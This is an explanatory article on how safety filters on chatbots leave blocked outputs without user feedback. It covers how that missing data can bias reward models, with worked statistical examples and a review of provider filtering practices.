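# Selection bias in feedback learned only from outputs that passed safety filters

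## How safety filters decide which outputs receive feedback

Selection bias is a systematic error in an estimate that arises when the observed cases differ from the cases the estimate should describe. A survey has this bias when the people who answer differ from those who do not. In large language model training, the observed cases are outputs that people have rated, chosen or otherwise reacted to. Developers use these reactions to train a reward model, which scores an output given its prompt, and then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores.

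Users can give feedback only on outputs they see, and commercial chatbots commonly run behind safety filters. A safety filter is any step that stops an output from reaching a user or a training set because a person or program judges it unsafe. Outputs that get through are passed outputs, and those the filter withholds are blocked outputs, which receive no user feedback. Whether the missing feedback distorts a reward model depends on how the filter works and what the reward model is for. Developers can train on the passed outputs anyway, reweight them, model the filter statistically, or pay people to label blocked outputs.

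### The path of one prompt

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver. The question is routine in a hospital, but a person planning self-harm might type the same words.

In many systems, a separate model called an input classifier assigns the prompt to a risk category before the chatbot's model runs. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, is one example. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its classifiers grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default, Microsoft filters anything graded medium or above, in both prompts and replies. If the pharmacist's question is graded medium or above, the service returns an error and the model never runs. The hospital's software still has the prompt and the error code, but there is no reply to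 rate unless someone runs the prompt again without the filter.

Developers can apply a safety classifier to the prompt, the reply or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. Filtering only the reply gave users the largest share of safe, relevant answers, probably because the models responded safely to many prompts that an input filter would have blocked. Filtering both exposed users to fewer harmful replies. The researchers count every blocked harmless prompt as a failure because nobody observes what the model would have written.

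Some filters act on people instead of single prompts. In its safety checks for GPT-5, OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user, and it blocks that identifier from its models after a high-confidence violation. The system then loses all of that person's feedback, even on harmless subjects.

If the prompt gets through, the model writes an output, which may be a refusal. Users can rate a refusal like any other output. A pharmacist who reads "I can't advise on doses" can press thumbs-down, and the developer receives that rating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the stop code "refusal" when a classifier cuts a reply off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these stops from refusals written by the model, which arrive as standard text with no special code. A researcher who searches the logs for that code will therefore find blocked outputs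 but miss the model's own refusals.

An output classifier checks a reply after the model has written it or while the model is still writing. Checking during writing matters because chatbots usually stream their replies, displaying the text piece by piece. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can stop a request before any text appears or partway through a reply, in which case developers should discard the partial text. The response usually includes a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger these classifiers. When Microsoft's filter detects a violation, it usually withholds a non-streamed reply entirely but cuts off a streamed one at that point. For users it suspects of violations, OpenAI may delay streaming while it runs additional checks, and it shows no text if the reply fails them.

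Providers also differ in what they return after a block. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that a block on Gemini models removes the reply's text but returns the reason and a set of harm scores. In Google's example, the "dangerous content" category has a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43, and the text field is missing. A developer with that record knows the prompt and roughly why the filter acted, but cannot read the blocked reply. In a newer Gemini interface, described in Google's *Safety settings*, blocking either the prompt or the reply produces an error without returning the blocked content.

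The same reply can pass one day and be blocked another. When Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, with an error message in the results. Microsoft has also announced an asynchronous filter that returns text without waiting for the check. Google turns its configurable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, though other filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, stay on. Thresholds can also change between model versions. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable, and continued to work on the classifiers in the meantime.

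A blocked request doesn't always end the conversation, because Anthropic lets developers send it to a second Claude model. The response then names the model that answered. If the first model had already streamed part of a reply, the second continues from that text, so a user's thumbs-up would apply to text from both models. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model, so the log doesn't show how the first would have answered them. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published by Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Claude Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback. Even so, fallback may not be rare among questions about malware or laboratory methods, which the classifiers look for.

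Hu and colleagues tested another kind of replacement, in which a model rewrites a flagged reply and the filter checks the new version. Their system attempted a rewrite on 4.07% of turns in a public test set and on 9.6% in an internal set deliberately stocked with harmful prompts. Here too, the user rates text that the original model did not write. A developer who attaches that rating to the original reply introduces an error unrelated to missing feedback.

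When a user rates a reply that has passed the safety filter, the rating can change what the company may do with the conversation. For consumer accounts, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic does not train on business customers' chats by default, but the commercial version of the same article makes an exception for conversations on which someone submits feedback. OpenAI may also train on an entire rated conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Rated and unrated conversations therefore enter the training pool under different rules, before any safety screening of the training data.

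The rule that blocked outputs get no feedback has one apparent exception. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that users press thumbs-down, where the button is available, if they think a block is a mistake. The click records their opinion of the block, but they cannot rate the withheld text because they have not seen it.

Developers can still remove a reply after it passes the live filter. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity safeguards as layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and after-the-fact offline detection. Before training, developers screen the data again. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules and classifiers among its methods for removing illegal content from training data. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also used safety classifiers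 to reduce harmful or sensitive content in the data. Filtered transcripts are the conversations that remain after developers remove the blocked or flagged ones. If a screening classifier flags the pharmacist's conversation, developers remove her rating along with it. The GPT-6 Astra summary gives no count of rated conversations removed this way.

Outputs removed from a training set may still be stored. *How long do you store my data?* states that when Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It may also use flagged chats to train models for its safeguards team. Researchers inside the company could therefore examine text that outside developers never receive, but after two years they may have only the scores.

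### From feedback to a reward model

Feedback comes in several forms. A rating gives a single output a value, such as a thumbs-up or a mark from one to five. A pairwise choice records which of two outputs to the same prompt a person prefers. Implicit signals are actions users take for their own purposes, such as copying a reply into a document, asking for a new version, or leaving mid-conversation, which developers interpret as approval or disapproval. These signals cost nothing to collect but are harder to interpret. For example, a pharmacist may copy a reply because it is correct, or because she wants to show a colleague that it is wrong.

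Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one output on a five- or eight-point scale, and that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. Developers can also make pairs from ratings by matching the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some methods directly use thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels on individual outputs.

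The usual model of a pairwise choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a number, its reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that people prefer output A to output B is one half if the two rewards are equal, about 73% if r_A is higher than r_B by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and computes the reward. It is trained on pairs for which the annotator's choice is known. For each pair, the network computes both rewards, and the formula turns them into the probability of the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability by minimising its negative logarithm, which is the loss. The loss is 1.31 when the network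 gives the rejected output a reward higher by 1, since the annotator's choice then has a probability of 27%, and it falls to 0.31 when the chosen output's reward is higher by 1.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can show that one reply about painkillers is better than another without showing that either is good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

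When users compare two replies, blocking one also removes the feedback they would have given on the other, which doesn't happen when they rate replies individually. This can occur when a developer requests several replies at once from Microsoft's service, because the filter can withhold one and return the rest. The trained reward model can still compute a reward for the blocked reply if given its text, but it extrapolates that reward from other outputs.

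### Notation and the vocabulary of missing data

Let x be the prompt and y the output. The filter decision s is 1 if the output passed and 0 if the filter blocked it. The feedback r is what a user gives, or would give after seeing the output, and it is visible only when s = 1. An r with a subscript, such as r_A, is instead the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model estimates from that feedback. For the pharmacist, x is her question, y is the reply about doses, and r is her thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Even if the reply passes the filter, she may read it and press nothing.

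The target population is the set of prompts and outputs for which a reward estimate should be accurate. It depends on how the estimate will be used, so two developers with identical data can have different targets. If a developer wants to know how satisfied users are with the chatbot as it runs today, the target is the outputs that passed the filter. A developer who uses the reward model to train the next chatbot may need accurate scores for everything the chatbot writes during training, including replies that the live filter would block.

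An output's propensity is the probability that it passes the filter and receives feedback. If the filter passes 80% of replies of a certain kind and users rate 5% of the replies they see, the propensity is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Positivity is the condition that every output in the target population has a propensity above zero. A chatbot that always blocks self-harm text at medium severity or above violates positivity if its target population includes such text. If the filter occasionally went down and users rated some of the blocked kind of replies shown during the outages, those replies would have a small positive propensity.

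Feedback can be lost through truncation or censoring. Truncation deletes the whole record. If a company strips flagged conversations out of a dataset before passing it to researchers, the researchers can't tell what was removed, or even how many conversations are missing. Censoring keeps the record but hides the feedback. A company that stores the pharmacist's prompt and the blocked reply has x, y and s = 0, but not r. Gemini's record of a blocked reply falls between the two, since it keeps the prompt and the harm scores but not y.

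Statisticians also classify missing data by the reason for the gap. Feedback is missing at random if, among cases that look the same in the recorded data, the chance that it is missing does not depend on what the feedback would have been. For the filter's part in this, the condition is

P(s = 1 | x, y, r) = P(s = 1 | x, y)

Feedback can be missing at random even when the gaps follow a strong pattern. Suppose a filter blocks each reply that names a prescription drug with probability one half, and a log keeps the text of every reply. Feedback on drugs will be scarce, but among replies that name a drug, those that users would have liked are as likely to pass as those they would have hated. Feedback is missing not at random if its absence still depends on its own value after we account for the recorded data. For example, if a thousand people read the same reply and only the delighted and the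 furious press a feedback button, the lukewarm opinions are missing because they are lukewarm, and nothing in x or y distinguishes the people who held them from the rest.

Economists make a similar distinction. In selection on observables, whether feedback exists depends only on information that the estimator also has. A filter that reads only the current prompt and reply is an example, if the reward model receives the same two texts. In selection on unobservables, whether feedback exists depends on something that is missing from the estimator's data and also affects the feedback. OpenAI reports that it has improved its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra at handling context from across conversations. A filter of that kind might be paired with a reward model that receives only the current conversation. If the pharmacist argued with the chatbot about overdoses the previous evening, the filter may block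 a reply today that it would have shown to a colleague with the same question. The argument may also have made her inclined to rate the chatbot lower. The reward model would receive the same x and y for both women, without any record of the argument.

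## When filtering biases a reward estimate

Developers use feedback to estimate two quantities. The average reward over all outputs, E[r], measures how well a chatbot serves its users overall. The reward of a given output, E[r | x, y], is what a reward model estimates, and it is the average feedback users would give reply y if they had typed prompt x. A filter can bias the estimate of the overall average and still leave the estimated reward of each passed output correct, so developers have to know which quantity they need.

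Let s = 1 now mean that the output passed and its feedback reached the training set. Developers then observe E[r | x, y, s=1]. Because s is either 0 or 1, this equals E[rs | x, y] divided by P(s=1 | x, y), and subtracting the true reward gives the bias:

E[r | x, y, s=1] − E[r | x, y] = Cov(r, s | x, y) / P(s=1 | x, y)

The covariance is taken across people who receive the same reply to the same prompt. If those who like the reply are also more likely to have their feedback survive, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too high. Because of the division, a given covariance biases the estimate more for replies that rarely pass.

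### Filters that read only the text

Suppose the filter reads the prompt and the reply, and the reward model receives the same two texts. By Bayes' rule, the feedback on passed outputs has the distribution

P(r | x, y, s=1) = P(s=1 | x, y, r) × P(r | x, y) / P(s=1 | x, y)

Feedback is then missing at random, so P(s=1 | x, y, r) equals P(s=1 | x, y). The two terms cancel, which leaves P(r | x, y), and therefore

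E[r | x, y, s=1] = E[r | x, y]

The equation holds for every output with some chance of passing, even if the filter is strict, badly designed or biased against a subject. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) brought this result from statistics and econometrics into machine learning. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proved the converse, that if selection and outcome remain dependent given the inputs, no method can recover the true relationship from the selected data alone without further assumptions.

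Zadrozny also tested learning methods under this kind of selection by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data, then measuring errors on the full population. As the sample grew, the extra error from the skewed sample shrank for logistic regression, but the error rose for naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats input features as independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training a reward model on pairs is logistic regression on reward differences, so the logistic result is the relevant one here.

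The overall average has no such protection. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies and the filter passes 900, which users rate 0.70 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter blocks the other 100, which users would have rated 0.20. The developer sees an average of 0.70, but the true one is

(900 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.65

The developer cannot do this calculation, because nobody rated the blocked replies and so the 0.20 is unknown. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) shows that the average can still be bounded. It would be 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 if all 100 blocked replies deserved a 0, and 0.73 if they all deserved a 1. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about how the filter works, and their width, 0.10, equals the share of replies without feedback.

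Manski applied the bounds to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers met 106 men in December 1985 but could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share with a home was 33% among the men they found and between 20% and 59% among all 106, depending on how many of the missing 42 had one.

The same arithmetic is less useful for ordinary user feedback, because most replies go unrated. If users rate only 5% of the replies that pass, the developer has ratings for 45 of the 1,000 replies, and the bounds run from about 0.03 to 0.99. The bounds narrow again if paid annotators rate every passed reply, or if the developer assumes that users who rate a reply are typical of those who see it. Even narrow bounds may not show which of two chatbots is better. Suppose a second chatbot has an observed average of 0.66 and a filter that blocks only 2% of its replies.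 Its true average lies between 0.647 and 0.667, inside the first chatbot's range of 0.63 to 0.73, so either chatbot could be better.

A filter with a fixed threshold raises a separate problem because it gives some outputs a propensity of zero, meaning they have no chance of passing. Applying Bayes' rule to these blocked outputs would require dividing by zero, so the equation for passed outputs doesn't apply to them, and the model can only extrapolate their rewards.

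### How a misspecified reward model brings the bias back

A reward model recovers the true relationship between text and feedback only if it is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces that relationship exactly. Otherwise, fitting some outputs better means fitting others worse, and training favours the outputs that appear most often.

For example, replies about medicines might contain little, some or a lot of detail, with each level equally common before filtering. Users prefer the middle level. The filter passes every reply with little or some detail, but only a tenth of those with a lot. The developer then uses least squares to fit a straight line relating reward to detail in the replies that passed, although the true reward rises and then falls as detail increases.

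| Detail in the reply | True mean rating | Line fitted to all replies | Line fitted to passed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Some | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A lot | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A straight line overrates the most detailed replies by 0.10 without the filter and by 0.40 with it. The ratings of the few detailed replies that passed are accurate, but there are too few to lower the line much. If the filter blocked all of them, the line would predict 1.20, which is off the scale. A model with a separate value for each level of detail would be well specified. It would estimate 0.60 for the most detailed replies from the tenth that passed, with more noise than without the filter, and it would have no estimate if none passed.

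Statisticians call the general problem covariate shift, which Shimodaira analysed in 2000. The inputs differ between training and use, but the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that a misspecified model converges to the best fit to the training distribution, which can be far from the best fit to the target. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a broad class of well-specified models, no method beats ordinary training on the selected data by more than a constant factor. The paper's error bound grows as the selected data carry less information about the parameters that matter for the target. The guarantee fails when the model is misspecified, and weighting the data can then work better.

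Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. This is plausible for text resembling the training data but less reassuring for combinations of features that a filter has made rare, because a flexible model can fit the passed outputs in many ways that give different rewards to the blocked ones.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes when a reward model can be right about text that wasn't in its training data. Suppose the reward depends only on a limited set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and topic. The training data then need to cover every combination of those features, but not every text. A safety filter can remove a whole combination. If it blocks every detailed reply about overdoses, the reward model has to extrapolate how users value detail on that subject from how they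 value it on others.

In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on new pairs with a negative correlation. The models predicted 64.5% of choices correctly when the training data had no correlation, but only 57.8% when it had a correlation of 0.9. The models trained at 0.9 still reached 67.6% on new pairs that resembled their training data. A developer who tested only on outputs that passed the filter would see this higher figure. Accuracy fell because the training data had too few examples of the rare combinations. Unlimited data would have solved the problem, since no combination was completely missing.

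Another of their experiments more closely resembles safety filtering. In the dataset, some people had judged replies to ordinary prompts for helpfulness, and others had judged replies to provocative prompts for harmlessness. Synthetic labels supplied the opposite judgements. When the training data contained no helpfulness judgements on provocative prompts and no harmlessness judgements on ordinary ones, all three reward models they tried were just under 55% accurate on those combinations, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose as they added examples of the missing combinations.

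### Filters that use something the reward model lacks

Now suppose the filter also uses account history, which the reward model never receives. Half of the users who ask a certain medical question have clean accounts and half have earlier flags. Each user compares reply A, which gives a dose, with reply B, which recommends seeing a doctor. Among users with clean accounts, 90% prefer A, compared with 30% of flagged users, so the true share preferring A is 60%. The filter passes 80% of the pairs from clean accounts but only 20% of those from flagged accounts.

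| Group | Pairs before filtering | Pairs that survive | Surviving choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accounts | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Flagged accounts | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,900 |

In the surviving data, 3,900 of 5,000 users prefer A, or 78%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds of preferring one to the other, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27, when the true gap is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The bias formula also gives the 18-percentage-point difference between the surviving preference rate of 78% and the true rate of 60%. The covariance between preferring A and surviving is 0.39 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09, and dividing by the overall survival rate of 0.50 gives 0.18.

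A hundred times as much data would produce the same 78%. The reward model also can't detect the problem from the texts, because every record contains the same prompt and the same two replies. If the filter were lenient with flagged accounts and strict with clean ones, the observed share preferring A would be 42%, and the model would rank B above A even though most users prefer A. The bias disappears if both groups have the same preferences or the same survival rate.

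The developer could also remove the bias by recording the group. Bareinboim and colleagues showed that this correction requires only the value of the variable behind the selection for each surviving record and that variable's distribution in the whole population. Here the developer would take the undistorted preference within each group and weight it by the group's true share: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. If the developer has only a count of the lost pairs, Manski's bounds put the true share between 39% and 89%, which is too wide a range to show which reply users prefer. If the company truncated the data and kept no count, the developer can't calculate even those bounds.

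The true figure of 60% is itself a compromise, since neither group holds that view. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for influences on people's judgements that are missing from the training data. It proves that preference learning combines the conflicting judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives on average. The two groups have equal weight before filtering, but clean accounts have 80% of the weight afterwards. No developer chose this change, and in the reward model's scores it looks like a fact about the replies.

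Hidden user traits can bias a reward estimate even without a filter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. If experts write most of the specialised prompts, a reward model may wrongly learn that anyone asking such a question prefers a technical answer. Statisticians call this confounding. There was no confounding in the table above, because every user asked the same question and saw the same two replies.

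Economists met the filtering version of the problem in data on wages. A survey records what employed people earn but not what others would have been offered, and an unrecorded trait may affect both whether people work and how much they could earn. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Bias As A Specification Error*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, treated the bias as a term missing from the regression. In the usual version of the model, an output passes when a score a plus an unseen influence u exceeds zero. The feedback also contains an unseen influence, with standard deviation σ, and the two influences follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The missing term is then

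bias = ρ × σ × φ(a)/Φ(a)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the probability of passing. If ρ is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, feedback on an output with a 50% chance of passing is too high by 0.36 on average. For an output with a 5% chance, the bias is 0.93. The Heckman correction estimates this term and removes it, under assumptions that need their own examination.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated such data with the same ρ and σ and trained groups of neural networks on the cases that passed. The networks all learned the same biased average, so disagreement among them, which developers often use to detect unreliable predictions, did not reveal the bias. In regions where few cases passed, their 90% intervals contained the true outcome only 64.4% of the time.

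### Feedback removed because of its own value

Records can also disappear after a user has responded, and because of the response. Suppose a thumbs-down sends a conversation to a safety review, which deletes half of the conversations it receives, while every conversation with a thumbs-up stays. A reply that 60% of users like will appear to have 75% approval, because 60 thumbs-up remain for every 20 thumbs-down. One that 80% like will appear to have 89%. In general,

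observed odds of approval = true odds × (survival rate of thumbs-up / survival rate of thumbs-down)

Here the survival ratio is 2, so the odds double for both replies, from 1.5 to 3 and from 4 to 8. The second reply's odds are 2.67 times the first's both before and after the deletions. In general, when selection depends only on the outcome, the odds ratio can still be recovered from the selected data, a result that Bareinboim and colleagues trace to work from 1951. They proved that the probabilities cannot be recovered from the same data. A developer who only ranks replies would lose nothing, but one who shows users any reply with over 70% approval would wrongly show the first reply. A developer who knew the true overall approval rate from another source, such as a small survey, could work back to the survival ratio.

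Ranking is reliable only if the survival ratio is the same for all replies. Suppose the review deletes half of the thumbs-down on replies that give a dose and none on other replies. A reply that gives a dose and has 60% approval will then appear to have 75%, and will rank above a reply without a dose that 70% of users like.

Screening can bias a reward estimate from pairwise data when the rule depends on which reply the user chose, rather than only on the replies themselves. Suppose 1,000 users compare replies A and B, a safety classifier flags A, and 600 users choose A while 400 choose B. If the developer deletes three quarters of the pairs regardless of the user's choice, 150 choices of A and 100 of B remain, so A's share is still 60%. If the developer deletes three quarters of only the pairs in which the user chose A, 150 choices of A and all 400 of B remain. A's share falls to 27%, and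 its estimated reward relative to B's changes from 0.41 to −0.98. A developer might want this result because it teaches the chatbot to avoid flagged replies. But the reward then mixes users' preferences with the effect of the screening rule, and the two can't be separated later without knowing the deletion rate.

This kind of selection also distorts comparisons on a continuous scale. The encyclopedia entry *Sample Selection Bias* describes a classic 1977 study by Hausman and Wise of how education affects income, using a sample limited to people earning under $15,000. Because education raises incomes, the limit excludes more of the well educated, and those who remain earn unusually little for their schooling. Education therefore appears to raise income less than it does. Comparisons based on ratings from one to ten would be distorted similarly if a company discarded the highest or lowest ratings.

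Implicit signals lose negative feedback in another way. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a copied reply as the product of two hidden events: the user liked the reply and was inclined to act. A reply that nobody copied may have been bad, or it may have been good conversation that nobody needed to paste anywhere. Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a friendly chat, but half of those who like the answer copy it and only 5% of those who like the chat do. If the developer counts every uncopied reply as a failure, the answer scores 0.40 and the chat 0.04. Because the log contains every reply, counting missing records would not reveal this bias.

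### What pairwise choices identify

A reward is identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Pairwise choices identify only the differences in reward between outputs linked by a chain of comparisons. If A beats C in 73% of comparisons and C beats B in 73%, each reward gap is about 1, so the gap between A and B is about 2, even if nobody has compared them directly. According to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), if the outputs fall into groups with no comparisons between them, no number of comparisons within the groups can rank an output in one group against an output in another.

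If the filter always blocks a reply C, then C appears in no observed pair. The training loss is a sum over observed pairs, so it doesn't depend on C's reward, r_C. Setting r_C to −10 or to 10 gives the same loss. Manski's bounds don't help either, because the share of users who would prefer C to A could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the gap between r_C and r_A could be any number. Blocking C can also prevent the developer from estimating the reward gap between A and B, if those two were connected only through comparisons with C.

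This gap in the data is easy to miss with a neural reward model, because the model still outputs a value for r_C, using the same parameters it uses for other replies. That value is reliable only to the extent that whatever makes users like or dislike C also appears, in the same combinations, among the replies that passed.

For the estimate to be finite, the outputs must be connected by comparisons, and each output and each group of outputs must also win at least once against the rest, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) sets out. If an output loses every comparison, lowering its reward always improves the fit, so the best estimate is minus infinity. This would happen to reply A if the screening rule above deleted every pair in which the user chose it. In practice, training stops at a finite value that reflects the training settings as much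 as the users' choices.

Some systems replace a blocked reply with a canned refusal, such as "I can't help with that." If users compare the refusal with A and 95% prefer A, the developer learns that A's reward exceeds the refusal's by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The result would be the same whether the blocked reply, C, was far better or far worse than the refusal. If the developer stores the user's choice with the text of C, the reward model learns to give C the same reward as the refusal. Across many prompts, it would learn to do this for every blocked reply, from a helpful answer about painkillers to instructions for a poison.

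Comparisons between responses to the same prompt stay the same if a constant is added to all of that prompt's rewards. The same canned refusal appears under thousands of prompts, but to use it as a fixed zero, the developer would have to assume that it is worth the same to a pharmacist asking about a dose as to someone asking how to poison a neighbour.

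## The case for training on the outputs that passed

The simplest way to handle missing feedback is to train the reward model on the ratings and choices that exist, giving each one equal weight, without estimating what users would have thought of blocked outputs. The case for doing this is strongest when the chatbot will run behind the same filter that shaped the data.

### The argument from an unchanged filter

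Let p be the probability that the filter passes reply y to prompt x, and let c be the value users place on the block message they see otherwise. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who sees a reply rates it. The average value of writing y is then

V(x, y) = p × E[r | x, y, s=1] + (1 − p) × c

The only rating in the formula is the average from users who saw the reply. If the filter always blocks y, p is zero and V equals c, regardless of how users would have rated y. Pairwise choices can't identify the reward of a reply that is always blocked, but a developer with this target doesn't need that reward.

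For example, suppose a reply that states a dose passes the filter for 60% of users. Those users rate it 0.9 on average, and a block message is worth 0.1. Writing that reply is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A more cautious reply that always passes and earns 0.7 is better with this filter, even though users prefer the first reply when they get it. The developer can estimate every term from the running system if the logs record blocks.

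The argument also covers filters that use information the reward model lacks. In the earlier example of a filter that reads account history, 78% of the surviving choices favoured reply A, compared with 60% of all users. If the filter keeps passing the same mix of accounts, 78% of the people who see the two replies will prefer A, so 78% is the right figure for this target and correcting it to 60% would introduce an error. The argument doesn't cover feedback that a safety review deletes after users have responded, because those users still see the replies.

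Filtering also keeps the reward model from learning from the approval that some users would give to harmful replies. If a filter blocks instructions for making a poison, nobody can give them a thumbs-up.

The third advantage is low variance. Corrections usually weight some cases more heavily than others or estimate extra quantities, so their results vary more from sample to sample. Suppose an uncorrected estimate has a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, while a corrected one has no bias and a standard error of 0.05. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the squared standard error, is 0.0005 for the uncorrected estimate and 0.0025 for the corrected one. With 100 times as much data, both standard errors fall by a factor of ten, and the mean squared error becomes about 0.0004 for the uncorrected estimate and 0.000025 for the corrected one. Low variance is therefore a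 weaker reason to skip the correction for a company with millions of ratings than for a research group with a few thousand.

Developers' practical experience also supports training on the outputs that passed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reviews work in which researchers kept only preference pairs with a suitable reward gap, or discarded incorrect solutions and fine-tuned on the rest, and concludes that such filtering reduces the exploitation of flawed rewards. Those filters removed unreliable or wrong examples, so they support safety filtering only indirectly. The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions to the outputs they receive. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a test against the previous version, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages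 fell by 3.13%.

### What datasets keep

Curators of public preference data can treat the same kind of conversation very differently. On Arena, a public website, people send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, published 33,000 of these conversations with their votes in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). It tried to remove every conversation containing personal information, but deliberately kept many that a safety classifier had flagged. It labeled each record with the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier and a tag from its own toxicity classifier, so researchers can train a reward model with and without the flagged conversations and compare the results. LMSYS also warned against training chatbots on the data without suitable filtering, so each later developer has to choose a filter.

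LMArena, which now runs the site, later released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The main fields in the dataset's description cover the vote, text, subject category and formatting, but not moderation flags or refusals. Voters could mark both replies as bad, but that label doesn't distinguish two refusals from two wrong answers, so a researcher would have to identify refusals from the text. LMArena promised in an archived version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish every vote behind its leaderboard from July 2025, but only a portion of the prompts and replies. A vote without its text can help rank chatbots but can't train a reward model to score replies. The policy requires personal data to be removed before sharing but has no rule for flagged conversations.

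Arena also accesses many models through the companies' own interfaces. Any filter a company runs there can block outputs before anyone votes on them, so even a dataset that keeps every flagged conversation may lack those outputs.

Some text exists only because it passes a particular filter. Hu and colleagues rewrote blocked replies with a system whose instructions they optimised separately for each of two filters. In their internal test, 117 of 120 blocked replies passed after rewriting, and annotators judged all 117 safe and relevant. In a review of 109 rewrites, however, those that still answered the question had shrunk from an average of 382 words to 248, and those that had become refusals from 326 to 61. Some replies on subjects close to self-harm had lost their information about crisis services. A reward model trained on such rewrites would learn how users rate text written to satisfy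 one filter, and another filter might have allowed the longer version.

Discarding data harms later analysis most when nobody records what was discarded. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and eight Indian languages by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing their rewards. Their software dropped every group of answers with identical rewards. This made sense for training, because the method learns from reward differences within a group, but it was unrelated to safety. In one run the software discarded 22% of all answers, and the logs don't show which ones.

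Discarding groups with equal rewards changed the mixture of tasks the model learned from. A task's share of the retained data is proportional to its share of the prompts multiplied by the fraction of its groups that are kept. If two kinds of task each supply half the prompts, and 90% of groups are kept for one but only 30% for the other, the first supplies 75% of the retained data. The fraction kept also changes during training, as the model goes from always failing a task to sometimes solving it to always solving it. Raj and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the mixture their model had actually seen.

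The missing records also weakened one of their findings. In the retained groups containing both scripts, answers in the Latin alphabet earned 0.168 more reward on average than answers in Indian scripts. Any discarded group with both scripts would have had a difference of zero, so including such groups would have reduced the average, but nobody can calculate by how much. Recording an identifier and a reward for each discarded group would have been enough to calculate the reduction. Safety-filtered feedback has the same problem when a company truncates its records, since the developer then loses p as well as the text.

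### When the filter changes

Filters often don't stay the same for long, because companies adjust thresholds, replace classifiers and move filters from prompts to replies. If a filter that reads only the text becomes stricter, every output that still passes would have passed before, so the old feedback covers it. If the filter becomes looser, users start to see replies for which the reward model's scores are only extrapolated. A replacement filter usually blocks some outputs that the old one passed and passes some that the old one blocked.

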